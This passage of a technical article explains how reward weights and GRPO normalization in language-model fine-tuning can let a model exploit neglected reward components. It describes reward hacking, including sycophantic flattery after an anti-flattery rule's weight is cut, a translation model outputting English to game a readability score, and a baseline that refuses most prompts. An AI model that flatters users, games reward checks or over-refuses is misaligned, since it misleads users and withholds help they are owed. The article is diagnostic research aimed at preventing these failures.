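# How reinforcement learning exploits reward components that have been given little weight

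## Rewards with several components, and what it means to neglect one

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, an automatic procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many updates, the model's behavior shifts toward whatever earns reward.

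Developers want several things at once, so the reward usually combines several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, the relative weighting of these scores shapes the model's final behaviour. Lowering one weight may produce exactly the change developers wanted. It may also remove the only check on a bad habit, which can then emerge and grow stronger during training.

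### How the training works

Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training looks for a policy with a high expected reward, J(π) = E[R(x, y)], averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the algorithm works from samples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) derives the update step by step. In its basic form, each sampled response pushes the parameters in the direction that makes that response more likely, in proportion to its reward. To reduce noise, practitioners replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt.

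Training therefore never reinforces a response that the policy doesn't sample, however much reward it would have earned. A score that is the same for every response to a prompt also has no effect on the advantage, whatever its weight.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the estimate of a typical reward. The older approach needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to make this estimate. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can change how much a reward component with a small weight affects training.

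Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of the starting model. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two distributions, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual reason for the penalty in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward. The penalty is optional, though. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks using GRPO with no effective KL penalty.

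### Where the scores come from

A component is one of the scores that make up the reward. Some components are reward models, networks that learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard assumption is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point higher than B, the person has a 73% chance of picking A. Other components are rules or automatic checks, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer.

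A rubric is a list of written criteria for a particular prompt, and a second language model decides whether the response meets each one. On their medical tasks, Plesner and colleagues give desirable criteria positive weights and faults negative weights. They add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divide by the total of the positive weights, so a response that meets every positively weighted criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

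The simplest way to get one number out of several is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

R is the combined reward and each wᵢ is a nominal weight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a sum of this kind, with every weight equal to one, to combine a rule-based score for reasoning, a general score (a reward model's output plus a format check) and a language score that discourages the model from mixing languages. Equal nominal weights do not give the components equal influence. A reward model's output may range over several points while a rule gives only 0 or 1, and a rule that every response already satisfies has no influence on the updates. A component's effective weight is how strongly it influences the updates, which can be very different from its nominal weight.

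### Second opinions and separate aims

The same formula covers two different collections of scores. A reward ensemble consists of several reward models that all estimate the same quantity. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset for the prompt, and the judge's error on that response. If the offsets are controlled for, judges who disagree cannot all be right, so disagreement is a sign of error. A common way to use this is pessimism, which means lowering a response's reward where that reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses pessimism at length.

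Averaging the judges' scores also helps, but less when their errors are correlated. If five judges' errors are independent and each have variance σ², the variance of the average error is σ²/5. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6σ², so averaging reduces the variance by only half as much. An error that all five judges share causes no disagreement between them, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify it from the scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

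The components of a multi-objective reward measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) gives informativeness and conciseness as its example of conflicting aims. A long, thorough answer can deserve full marks for informativeness and a poor mark for conciseness. Whoever sets the weights decides how much of one to give up for the other. One baseline in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) shows an extreme choice. It was trained on the harmlessness score alone and refused most prompts, which earned it the highest harmlessness score in the comparison and the lowest helpfulness score, and both scores may have been accurate.

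Reducing the weight on one member of an ensemble leaves the average estimating the same quality, with slightly more or less noise, whereas reducing the weight on one component of a multi-objective reward changes what the developers are asking for. Some components fit both descriptions. A rule against flattery measures something of its own, but it also lowers the scores of some responses that users overrate, so it serves as a check on user approval too.

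### One assistant, one cut

Suppose an assistant's reward has three components, each scored from 0 to 1. A reward model that predicts user approval has weight 0.6, a correctness check has weight 0.3, and a rule against flattery also has weight 0.3. The rule gives 1 to a response without flattery and 0 to a response with it. (The weights need not add up to 1, since multiplying them all by the same positive constant would not change which response scores higher.) After users complain that the assistant is cold, the developers cut the rule's weight to 0.1.

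A user sends the assistant a short story and asks whether the dialogue is punctuated properly and what the assistant thinks of the piece. Two candidate responses answer the punctuation question equally well, but one gives a measured opinion of the story while the other says it shows a rare gift.

| Response | Approval | Correctness | Rule | R with rule at 0.3 | R with rule at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
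| Measured | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Flattery raises approval by 0.3, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the combined reward. The rule outweighs that gain as long as its weight is above 0.18. At a weight of 0.1, the rule is a neglected component, meaning that its effective weight is too small to offset the pressure from the other components. A neglected component's blind spot is the set of behaviours that it marks down with little effect on the combined reward.

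The table does not determine what happens next. The property that the component measures may hold steady, perhaps because the starting model almost never flatters and so rarely earns the extra approval, or because the KL penalty exceeds the 0.08 gain. Flattery may also increase as part of an intended trade, in which the developers accept a fall in one component in return for gains in others. Or the policy may exploit the cut, which means that it gains combined reward through behaviour that scores badly on the neglected component and goes against the true objective. The true objective is what the developers want, as judged independently of the reward used in training. OpenAI gave an explanation of this kind for the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

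An intended trade-off and exploitation can produce identical scores. The rule reacts to strong praise whether or not it is deserved, and the correctness check covers only the punctuation. If the story is exceptional, the sentence about a rare gift is the sort of warmth the developers hoped to recover when they cut the weight. If the story is mediocre, the same sentence is false, and the user may act on it. In both cases the component scores are 0.9, 1 and 0, and the combined reward is 0.84.

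Somebody has to read the story and the response and judge the response without relying on the weights. If we assumed that the new weights express what the developers want, the response with the higher combined reward would always be the better one. Exploitation would then be impossible by definition, because anything that training produced would count as the trade the developers had asked for.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, make the same point with algebra. In the simplest case of their model, the policy chooses between a response that always earns an auxiliary reward, say for brevity, and a response that earns the primary reward, for correctness, with probability ρ below one. No response earns both. If the combined reward weights the two equally, GRPO settles on the brief response because its reward is easier to get. This is hacking if the developers care only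 about correctness and ρ is above zero. If they truly value correctness at w_P and brevity at some smaller w_A, it is hacking only when ρ·w_P is greater than w_A. With values of 0.6 and 0.4 and a success rate of one half, an attempt at correctness is worth 0.3 on average and a brief response 0.4, so the developers should be content with the brief response.

### What counts as reward hacking

The best-known formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions with expected values J₁ and J₂ form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

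J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy (the reward used in training) and J₂ is the true objective, this means that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. In the example of the mediocre story, π always gives the measured response and π′ always gives the flattering one. After the cut, moving from π to π′ raises the combined reward from 0.76 to 0.84 and makes the assistant worse.

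Skalse and colleagues give an example that is close to cutting a component's weight. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen), each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy omits the kitchen, with weights (1, 1, 0), no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it also omits the bedroom, with weights (1, 0, 0), cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy can therefore sometimes omit a term safely, but in this example that depends on the robot having only eight fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

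Language models sample their responses at random, and no combined reward is likely to rank behaviour exactly as the true objective does. The assistant's reward was therefore almost certainly hackable even before the weight was cut. Hackability alone is a weak criticism, and Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking". Cutting the weight matters because it changes where the reward reverses the true objective's ranking and how easily training reaches those reversals.

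Later definitions are narrower. Li and colleagues call it hacking only if the policy that maximizes the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that hacking requires a proxy that was reasonable to begin with. It also argues that a definition needs a threshold on the true reward, because a policy can fall short of the best possible without hacking anything. When a weight is cut, a sensible threshold is the true reward of the policy that the old weights would have produced.

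### Four claims to test

The worry that a cut creates a blind spot, and that training then exploits it, depends on four claims. Any of them can be false for a particular cut, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. The cut weakens the component's influence. Going from 0.3 to 0.1 looks like a loss of two thirds, but the effective weight may fall by much less, or may have been close to zero all along.
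2. Some behaviour that the developers would reject pays more than the alternatives once the component is weaker. If flattery raised approval by only 0.1, it would gain 0.06 in combined reward, and even the reduced rule would outweigh it.
3. Training finds that behaviour. The policy has to sample it now and then before any update can reinforce it. Ease probably matters: Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, report that training on a combined score often keeps improving the objectives that are easiest to optimize while others degrade, and praise is about as easy a thing to write as there is.
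4. The combined reward does not reveal the problem. The harm does not depend on this, but the chance of catching it does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that compressing many aims into one score gives very different behaviours the same number. A curve that climbs from 0.76 to 0.84 is also what a successful run looks like, and in most of the training runs of Li and colleagues the combined reward kept rising while correctness collapsed. Plotting the components separately would show the flattery rule's score dropping from 1 to 0, which still leaves open whether the developers should mind.

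## Measuring how much influence a weight has

The cut reduces the flattery rule's influence by an amount that depends on the prompt and on how the algorithm normalizes rewards. For some prompts the rule's effective weight barely changes, and for others it turns negative.

Under GRPO, the reward affects an update only through the advantage. For a weighted sum, the advantage splits into one term per component:

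A = (R − R̄)/σ_R = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)/σ_R

Bars mark averages over the group of responses to one prompt, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the combined reward in that group. A component's average level cancels out, so its influence depends on how much its weighted score varies between responses to the same prompt, relative to σ_R.

### Spread within a group

Suppose the assistant writes eight responses to a prompt. The approval scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, four responses are correct, and one flatters. With the original weights, the standard deviations of the weighted scores are 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for approval, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for correctness and 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.10 for the flattery rule. Approval has twice the nominal weight of correctness, but its weighted score varies less. If the approval model scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its weighted score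 would be 0.9, far larger than the other two, even with the same weights.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general relationship. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of component i's weighted score, and Xᵢ the sum of its covariances with the other weighted scores. In large groups, the correlation between the component and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σᵢσ_R).

If the components are uncorrelated, each weighted component's correlation with the advantage is σᵢ/σ_R, its standard deviation divided by that of the combined reward. Two such components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so GRPO trains almost entirely on the second. Multiplying the correlation by σᵢ/σ_R gives the component's share of the variance of the combined reward. The shares add up to 1, which makes them a convenient measure of effective weight within one group.

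The covariance term can reverse a component's influence. In the earlier short story example, if four of the eight responses are measured in tone and four flatter, the two components are perfectly negatively correlated, because flattery raises approval and lowers the rule's score. When the rule's weight is 0.3, its weighted spread is 0.15 against 0.09 for approval, and the formula gives it a correlation of +1 with the advantage. When its weight is 0.1, its weighted spread is 0.05 and the correlation is −1, so training lowers the rule's score even though its weight is still positive.

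At a weight of 0.18, the two components cancel and σ_R comes close to zero. GRPO then divides the small remaining differences by this very small number. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a known cause of instability, in which negative covariance shrinks the shared denominator and turns noise into large advantages.

Ichihara and colleagues tested their result on translation from English to Japanese. They rewarded accuracy, measured by the BLEURT metric, and readability, whose scores varied more within groups. They compared GRPO with their method, MO-GRPO, which standardizes each component separately and then adds the results. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the translations with those of the untrained model, and did not use these evaluations to train either method.

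| Model and training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Llama's readability score rose under GRPO partly because the model stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, an English paraphrase of the source text, scored 0.99 for readability. When the same model was trained to translate into Chinese, the share of its outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO. Training with MO-GRPO instead reduced it to 5.6%.

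Two further results suggest that the reward hacking came from the components' scales and the readability score, and that MO-GRPO is only one way to prevent it. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the Japanese task, they also prevented reward hacking by standardizing each component with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand from older data.

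A component can have a large spread but carry little information. In another of their tests, three rewards shared the same underlying value for each action, with added noise whose standard deviation was 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

### How standardization cancels a small weight

Consider a group of eight responses to a hard problem. None is correct, but two earn a component of weight w, say for brevity, and the other six earn nothing. The mean reward is 2w/8 = 0.25w. The standard deviation is w√(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433w. The advantages are therefore

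(w − 0.25w)/0.433w = +1.73 for the two brief responses, and

(0 − 0.25w)/0.433w = −0.58 for the other six.

The weight cancels, so the advantages are the same for every w > 0. In the general formula from Li and colleagues, if K of n responses earn the component and the rest earn nothing, those K responses each have an advantage of √((n − K)/K) and the others each have −√(K/(n − K)).

If one of the six longer responses is correct, and correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and five zeros, with a mean of 0.1375 and a standard deviation of 0.291. The advantages become +2.62 for the correct response, −0.13 for the brief ones and −0.47 for the rest. The one correct response turns a strong push toward brevity into a slight push away from it, and brevity's share of the reward variance falls from 100% to −1%.

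A component with a small weight can therefore drive training on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct response, compared with only 6% of groups if it solves the problem 30% of the time. In groups with no correct response, the advantages depend only on the minor components. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same cancellation in language-model agents that received a small extra reward for predictions. When the coefficient was varied tenfold, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and training collapsed in every case. Advantages could grow this large because the algorithm standardized over pools of up to 200 steps, and the largest possible advantage in a group of n is √(n − 1).

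The same cancellation can preserve the influence of a component whose weight has been cut. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and all eight responses are correct and equally well liked, but three begin by praising the question. The five plain responses get +0.77 and the three flattering ones get −1.29, whether the rule's weight is 0.3 or 0.1. An approval model rarely gives exact ties, but near ties have almost the same effect. If the approval scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, unrelated to flattery, cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the rule's share of the variance only from 99% to 94%.

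On the short story, where flattery does raise approval, the weight acts almost like a switch. All weights above 0.18 produce the same advantages, which favour the measured responses. Below 0.18, the advantages favour the flattering responses instead, and again don't vary with the weight. Other differences between real responses would make the change more gradual, but a cut from 0.3 to 0.2 might still have very little effect, while a further cut to 0.15 causes most of the shift towards flattery.

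### Safe weights depend on difficulty

Li and colleagues calculated how small an auxiliary weight must be to be safe in their two-component model. In this calculation, the policy can collect the auxiliary reward with certainty, attempt the primary task and succeed with probability ρ, or do nothing. They applied the expected GRPO update for groups of eight until the policy settled, and searched for the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which it settled on attempting the primary task.

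| ρ | No division by σ_R | GRPO, starting with 85% primary attempts | GRPO, starting with 10% primary attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe. The value of 0 means the auxiliary response won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001.

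The second column shows Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its threshold is exactly ρ, the point at which an attempt and an auxiliary response have the same expected reward. On easy prompts, GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight than this. If seven responses succeed and one earns only the auxiliary reward, that one gets an advantage of −2.65 however small the gap between the two weights. On hard prompts, GRPO tolerates less than Dr. GRPO, because many groups contain no success and the auxiliary response then gets its full advantage at any weight. No tested ratio is safe once ρ is 0.2 or lower if the policy starts with mostly primary attempts, or 0.45 or lower if it starts with few.

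A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts. A single weight used for all of them has to be below the lowest threshold in the set, and a few hard prompts bring that threshold to zero.

The outcome can be bad even when measured by the combined reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a success rate of 0.3, an attempt at the task gets an average reward of 0.27, while an auxiliary response gets 0.1. GRPO still settles on the auxiliary response if it starts with few attempts, so it isn't really maximizing the developers' weighted sum.

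These numerical results come from a very small model with a separate policy for each prompt. A language model might carry habits from easy prompts over to hard ones, which would help, or from hard prompts to easy ones. In Li and colleagues' training runs on real language models, lowering the weight was also an unreliable defence. Some overlap between the rewards also helps. When 10% of responses of either kind earn both rewards, a ratio of about 0.26 is safe even at ρ = 0.3, at least if training starts from a policy that favours primary attempts.

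### Normalizing each component separately

MO-GRPO rescales the reward components to have the same spread before adding them up. If the K components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale. For three components, this correlation is 0.58.

The normalization also cancels any weight applied before it. A developer who multiplies the flattery rule's output by 0.1 instead of 0.3 changes nothing under MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor fit for unequal priorities, such as safety and style. They suggest applying weights after the normalization but leave the details to future work. Equal influence can also leave scores almost unchanged when rewards conflict. When they used MO-GRPO to train Qwen on conflicting rewards for general quality and for matching a reference length, the quality score went from 5.55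 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the weights after normalizing each component, then normalizes the weighted sum over the whole batch of prompts. It is meant to address the way GRPO can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Take two responses and two components that are each worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1.) Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 for totals of 0 and 1 but ±1.41 for 0 and 2, so succeeding on both components counts for more than succeeding on one.

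The difference is easier to see in a larger group. Suppose one of eight responses is correct but long, four are brief but wrong, and three are long and wrong. With equal weights, GRPO gives the correct response and the brief ones the same advantage, +0.77. GDPO gives the correct response 2.65 − 1 = +1.65 and each brief one −0.38 + 1 = +0.62, because it normalizes each reward separately, which gives a rarer success a higher score.

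GDPO doesn't always distinguish between responses that earn different combinations of rewards. Liu and colleagues write that it would give non-zero advantages to three responses that each earn one reward, two of them the first reward and one the second. But with equal weights the advantages are all zero, because the two components' standardized scores are exact opposites and cancel. Li and colleagues prove the same for MO-GRPO. With unequal weights the scores no longer cancel.

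Normalizing each component separately changes how much influence a given weight has, so switching algorithms can leave a component with too little influence even if nobody cuts its weight. In the group of four measured and four flattering responses, GRPO with the original weights favours the measured ones. GDPO rescales both components to the same spread before applying those weights. A measured response then gets −0.6 from approval and +0.3 from the rule, so GDPO favours the flattering responses.

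Standardizing a component also causes problems when the component barely varies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation sets a lower bound on the noise in each prompt's gradient estimate, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. The theorem concerns a single reward, but standardizing components separately applies the same division to each one. If a reward model's scores differ only by random error, standardizing them gives that error as much influence as a real difference in another component.

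Removing the division by the standard deviation can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 76% with GRPO, 81% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without the division. They attribute the failure to instability. It may also be partly due to the difference in scale between the rewards, because without the division, a group in which only the format varies produces smaller advantages than a group in which correctness varies by several points.

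Normalization also does not remove differences in difficulty between objectives. Liu and colleagues report that an objective much easier than the others can dominate regardless of its weight. In Li and colleagues' model with equal weights and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO still settles on the auxiliary response if fewer than 18% of responses can earn both rewards.

### The optimizer

An optimizer turns the gradient computed from the advantages into a change in the parameters. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni et al., 2026) shows that this makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by φ multiplies the first average by φ and the second by φ², so φ cancels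 after the square root.

The result holds only without a KL penalty, because scaling the reward does not scale the penalty. It also requires the small constant in AdamW's denominator to be negligible. This constant is usually 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which may be large enough to matter when gradients are small.

AdamW cancels a factor that multiplies the whole reward, but it does not undo a cut to one weight. Only the ratios between weights therefore matter. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are equivalent to 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so cutting the flattery rule's weight to a third has the same effect as tripling the weights of approval and correctness.

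AdamW doesn't reproduce GRPO's cancellation on hard prompts either. Without division by σ_R, the two brief responses in the all-wrong group have advantages of only 0.075, while the correct response in the other group has 0.76. AdamW's averages combine gradients from many prompts, so its updates largely preserve that difference. If some parameters received almost all of their gradient from one component, AdamW might partly cancel that component's weight for them, but Fontana and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case.

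### Components that every response satisfies

A component is saturated when all the responses in a group get the same score on it. As Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *COPO*, training on a single reward then stalls, because all the advantages go to zero and the gradient vanishes. With several components, training continues on the others.

A saturated component has an effective weight of zero in the logs, and removing it would leave every advantage in the current batch unchanged. But it may still be needed later. Some components are saturated because the policy never showed the behavior they penalize, while others have trained that behavior away and would penalize it again if it returned.

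Suppose the assistant flatters in 1% of its responses to requests like the short story. About 92% of groups of eight then contain no flattery, so the rule has no effect on them. Most of the remaining groups contain one flattering response and seven measured ones. The flattering response gets an advantage of −2.65 when the rule's weight is 0.3 and +2.65 when it is 0.1, the most extreme values possible in a group of eight. The rule's average influence in the logs is small under both weights, but lowering the weight reverses the sign of this advantage, so each of these flattering responses makes further flattery more likely.

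Under GDPO, influence measured early in training may not hold later, because the batch step enlarges advantages when fewer groups vary in reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single objective, if rewards vary within only M of B groups, this step multiplies those groups' advantages by √(B/M). With variation in 4 groups out of 100, the factor is 5. Other reward components that still vary would make the factor smaller.

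### Estimating effective weights from logged rollouts

Developers can measure most of this before they change a weight, using responses that the policy has already written (rollouts).

1. Save every component's raw score for every response, with an identifier for the prompt. Check in the code whether the algorithm applies the weights before or after normalization and whether it divides by the standard deviation.
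2. For each group, compute every component's share of the variance, wᵢCov(rᵢ, R)/Var(R), leaving out groups where Var(R) is zero. This formula is for GRPO on a weighted sum. For GDPO, use the standardized scores in place of rᵢ and their weighted sum in place of R. Record how often each component varies at all, and how often its share is negative.
3. Report the results separately for groups with no correct response, some correct responses and only correct responses. An average over all prompts can hide a component that has no influence on easy prompts and complete control on hard ones.
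4. Recompute the advantages with the proposed weight. Count how many change sign, and read a sample of the responses whose advantages rise most. For the assistant, these might be stories where flattery now pays.
5. For a component that looks saturated, examine every group that contains a violation, however few there are. If there are none, add some violating responses from an earlier checkpoint, or write some, then score them with all the components and see whether the new weights would favour them.
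6. If the budget allows, compute the gradient from each component's term separately on a few batches. Advantages leave out response length, clipping (a limit on how much one update can change a response's probability) and the optimizer, all of which affect the final update.
7. Repeat the measurements during training, since success rates and spreads change as the policy does.

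## Predicting what happens to a component when its weight is cut

Effective weights describe how much each component contributes to the current update. Before cutting a weight, a developer also wants to know whether the component's score will keep rising, hold steady or fall afterwards. The developer can predict this for one small update with a short calculation on logged scores. Over a long run, the result also depends on things that the current logs may not contain, such as behaviours that the policy has hardly begun to produce.

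### One update

Lu and Jiang model an update as a step that raises the expected combined reward while paying a charge for moving away from the current policy π. The best such step multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηR), where η is the step size, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) · e^(ηR(x, y)) / Z(x)

For small η, e^(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR, and the scaling factor Z(x) is close to 1 + ηR̄(x), where R̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Dividing one by the other gives

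π⁺(y|x) ≈ π(y|x) · [1 + η(R(x, y) − R̄(x))].

So a response that beats the average becomes more likely in proportion to its margin. To see what this does to component m, multiply both sides by r_m and add up over all responses. The left side becomes the component's new average. The right side becomes its old average plus η times the covariance of r_m with R. Because R is a weighted sum, that covariance splits into one term per component:

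change in the average of r_m ≈ η Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(r_m, rⱼ)

Each covariance is computed over responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The approximation holds to first order, so its error shrinks with η² and is negligible for a small enough step.

The component's own weight appears only in the term with j = m, where the covariance is the component's variance. The other terms would remain even if that weight were zero.

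### The critical weight

Setting the change to zero and solving for w_m gives the weight at which the component's average stands still:

w_m* = −Σ_{j≠m} wⱼ Cov(r_m, rⱼ) / Var(r_m)

The component improves if its weight is above this critical value and declines if it is below. The ratio Cov(r_m, rⱼ)/Var(r_m) is the slope of a regression of component j on component m, so the formula adds up the reward gained from the other components when m falls by one point. For the short story, it gives the threshold of 0.18 found earlier.

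A real batch mixes many prompts. Suppose the logs show that the flattery rule's score has a variance of 0.04, a covariance of −0.02 with approval and a covariance of +0.005 with correctness. (A policy would produce these numbers if about 4% of its responses flattered, and if those responses scored 0.5 higher on approval than the rest and were correct 12.5 percentage points less often.) The critical weight is then

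−(0.6 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × 0.005) / 0.04 = 0.0105 / 0.04 = 0.2625.

When the rule's weight is 0.3, the sum in the covariance law is 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.0105 = +0.0015, so the rule's average score rises. When the weight is cut to 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.0105 = −0.0065, so the score falls more than four times as fast as it rose at 0.3.

The original weight was not far above the critical weight. If the true covariance with approval were −0.024, the critical weight would be 0.3225, and the rule's score would have been falling even before the cut. An estimate from logs can easily be off by that much, since a hundred groups of eight would contain only about 33 flattering responses.

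Changing the other weights also moves the threshold. Correctness supports the rule in this example, so removing the correctness check would raise the rule's critical weight to 0.3. Developers who want to set the rule's weight to 0.1 without a decline could also cut the approval weight to 0.275, which would lower the rule's critical weight to exactly 0.1.

For GRPO, each prompt's covariances should be divided by that prompt's σ_R before averaging, because GRPO divides each group's advantages by σ_R. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this division changes the size of a group's contribution but keeps the relative weights of the components within it. The division therefore doesn't change the critical weight on a single prompt, but it can change the critical weight across prompts. Suppose the rule's covariance with R is +0.010 on one prompt, where σ_R is 0.25, and −0.006 on another, where σ_R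 is 0.10. The plain average is positive, but after division the two prompts contribute +0.04 and −0.06, and the rule's score falls. The resulting averages depend slightly on the weights, because σ_R does, so developers should recompute them at the weight they propose.

### Components that the others support

If a component's covariances with all the others are zero or positive, its critical weight is zero or below. To first order, cutting its weight then doesn't lower its score, even if the weight goes to zero.

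The component may still improve more slowly than it would have without the cut. Suppose flattery irritated users slightly, so that the rule's covariance with approval was +0.002. The sum in the covariance law would be 0.0147 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.0067 at 0.1. The rule's score would rise in both cases, but less than half as fast at the lower weight. Whether that matters depends on how much the score can still improve.

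An average over prompts can also hide a conflict. For example, a rule against flattery might align with approval on coding questions, where praise is unnecessary, but conflict with it on poems. If most of the batch is coding questions, the average covariance is positive even as flattery increases in the feedback on poems.

### From one update to many

The covariance law describes the current policy, but it is easy to follow over many updates when there are only two kinds of response. Lu and Jiang find that in this case each update adds the same amount, η times the reward gap, to the log-odds of the response with the higher reward.

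On the short story, the flattering response earns 0.08 more reward than the measured one when the rule has a weight of 0.1. If the step size is 1 and the policy starts out flattering 1% of the time, flattery passes 50% after 58 updates and reaches 99% after 115. The covariance of the rule's score with R is about −0.0008 at the start and −0.02 at the halfway point, so the rule's score is then falling 25 times as fast. A small negative covariance at the start therefore doesn't mean the decline will stay slow.

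Nor does rarity help much. A policy that flattered 0.1% of the time would pass 50% after 87 updates, only 29 later. The critical weight is 0.18 whatever the starting rate, because the variance and the covariance shrink together as flattery gets rarer. (The formula uses exact expectations. Real runs learn from samples, so rarity helps somewhat more there.)

With more than two kinds of response, the sign of the covariance between approval and the rule can change during training. Suppose 20% of responses to the story are clumsy flattery that doesn't address the question, scoring 0.2 on approval and 0 on the rule. Another 78% are measured, and 2% are skilful flattery that users like. The covariance is positive at first, because most of the flattery is clumsy and users dislike it, so the rule's score would rise even with a weight of zero. At a weight of 0.1 and a step size of 1, its average rises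 from 0.78 to 0.94 in nine updates as the clumsy responses disappear. Then it falls, and by update 46 more than half of the responses are skilful flattery. A developer who measured the covariances before training, or watched the rule's score for only the first nine updates, would have concluded that the cut was safe.

### Tests on language models

Lu and Jiang tested how often one objective suffers while others improve, which they call cross-objective interference. In their main experiment, models learned to solve problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, for three rewards of 0 or 1:

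- accuracy, for a correct final answer in a box,
- clarity, for a boxed answer with visible steps, and
- conciseness, for a response shorter than the running average of the run's earlier responses.

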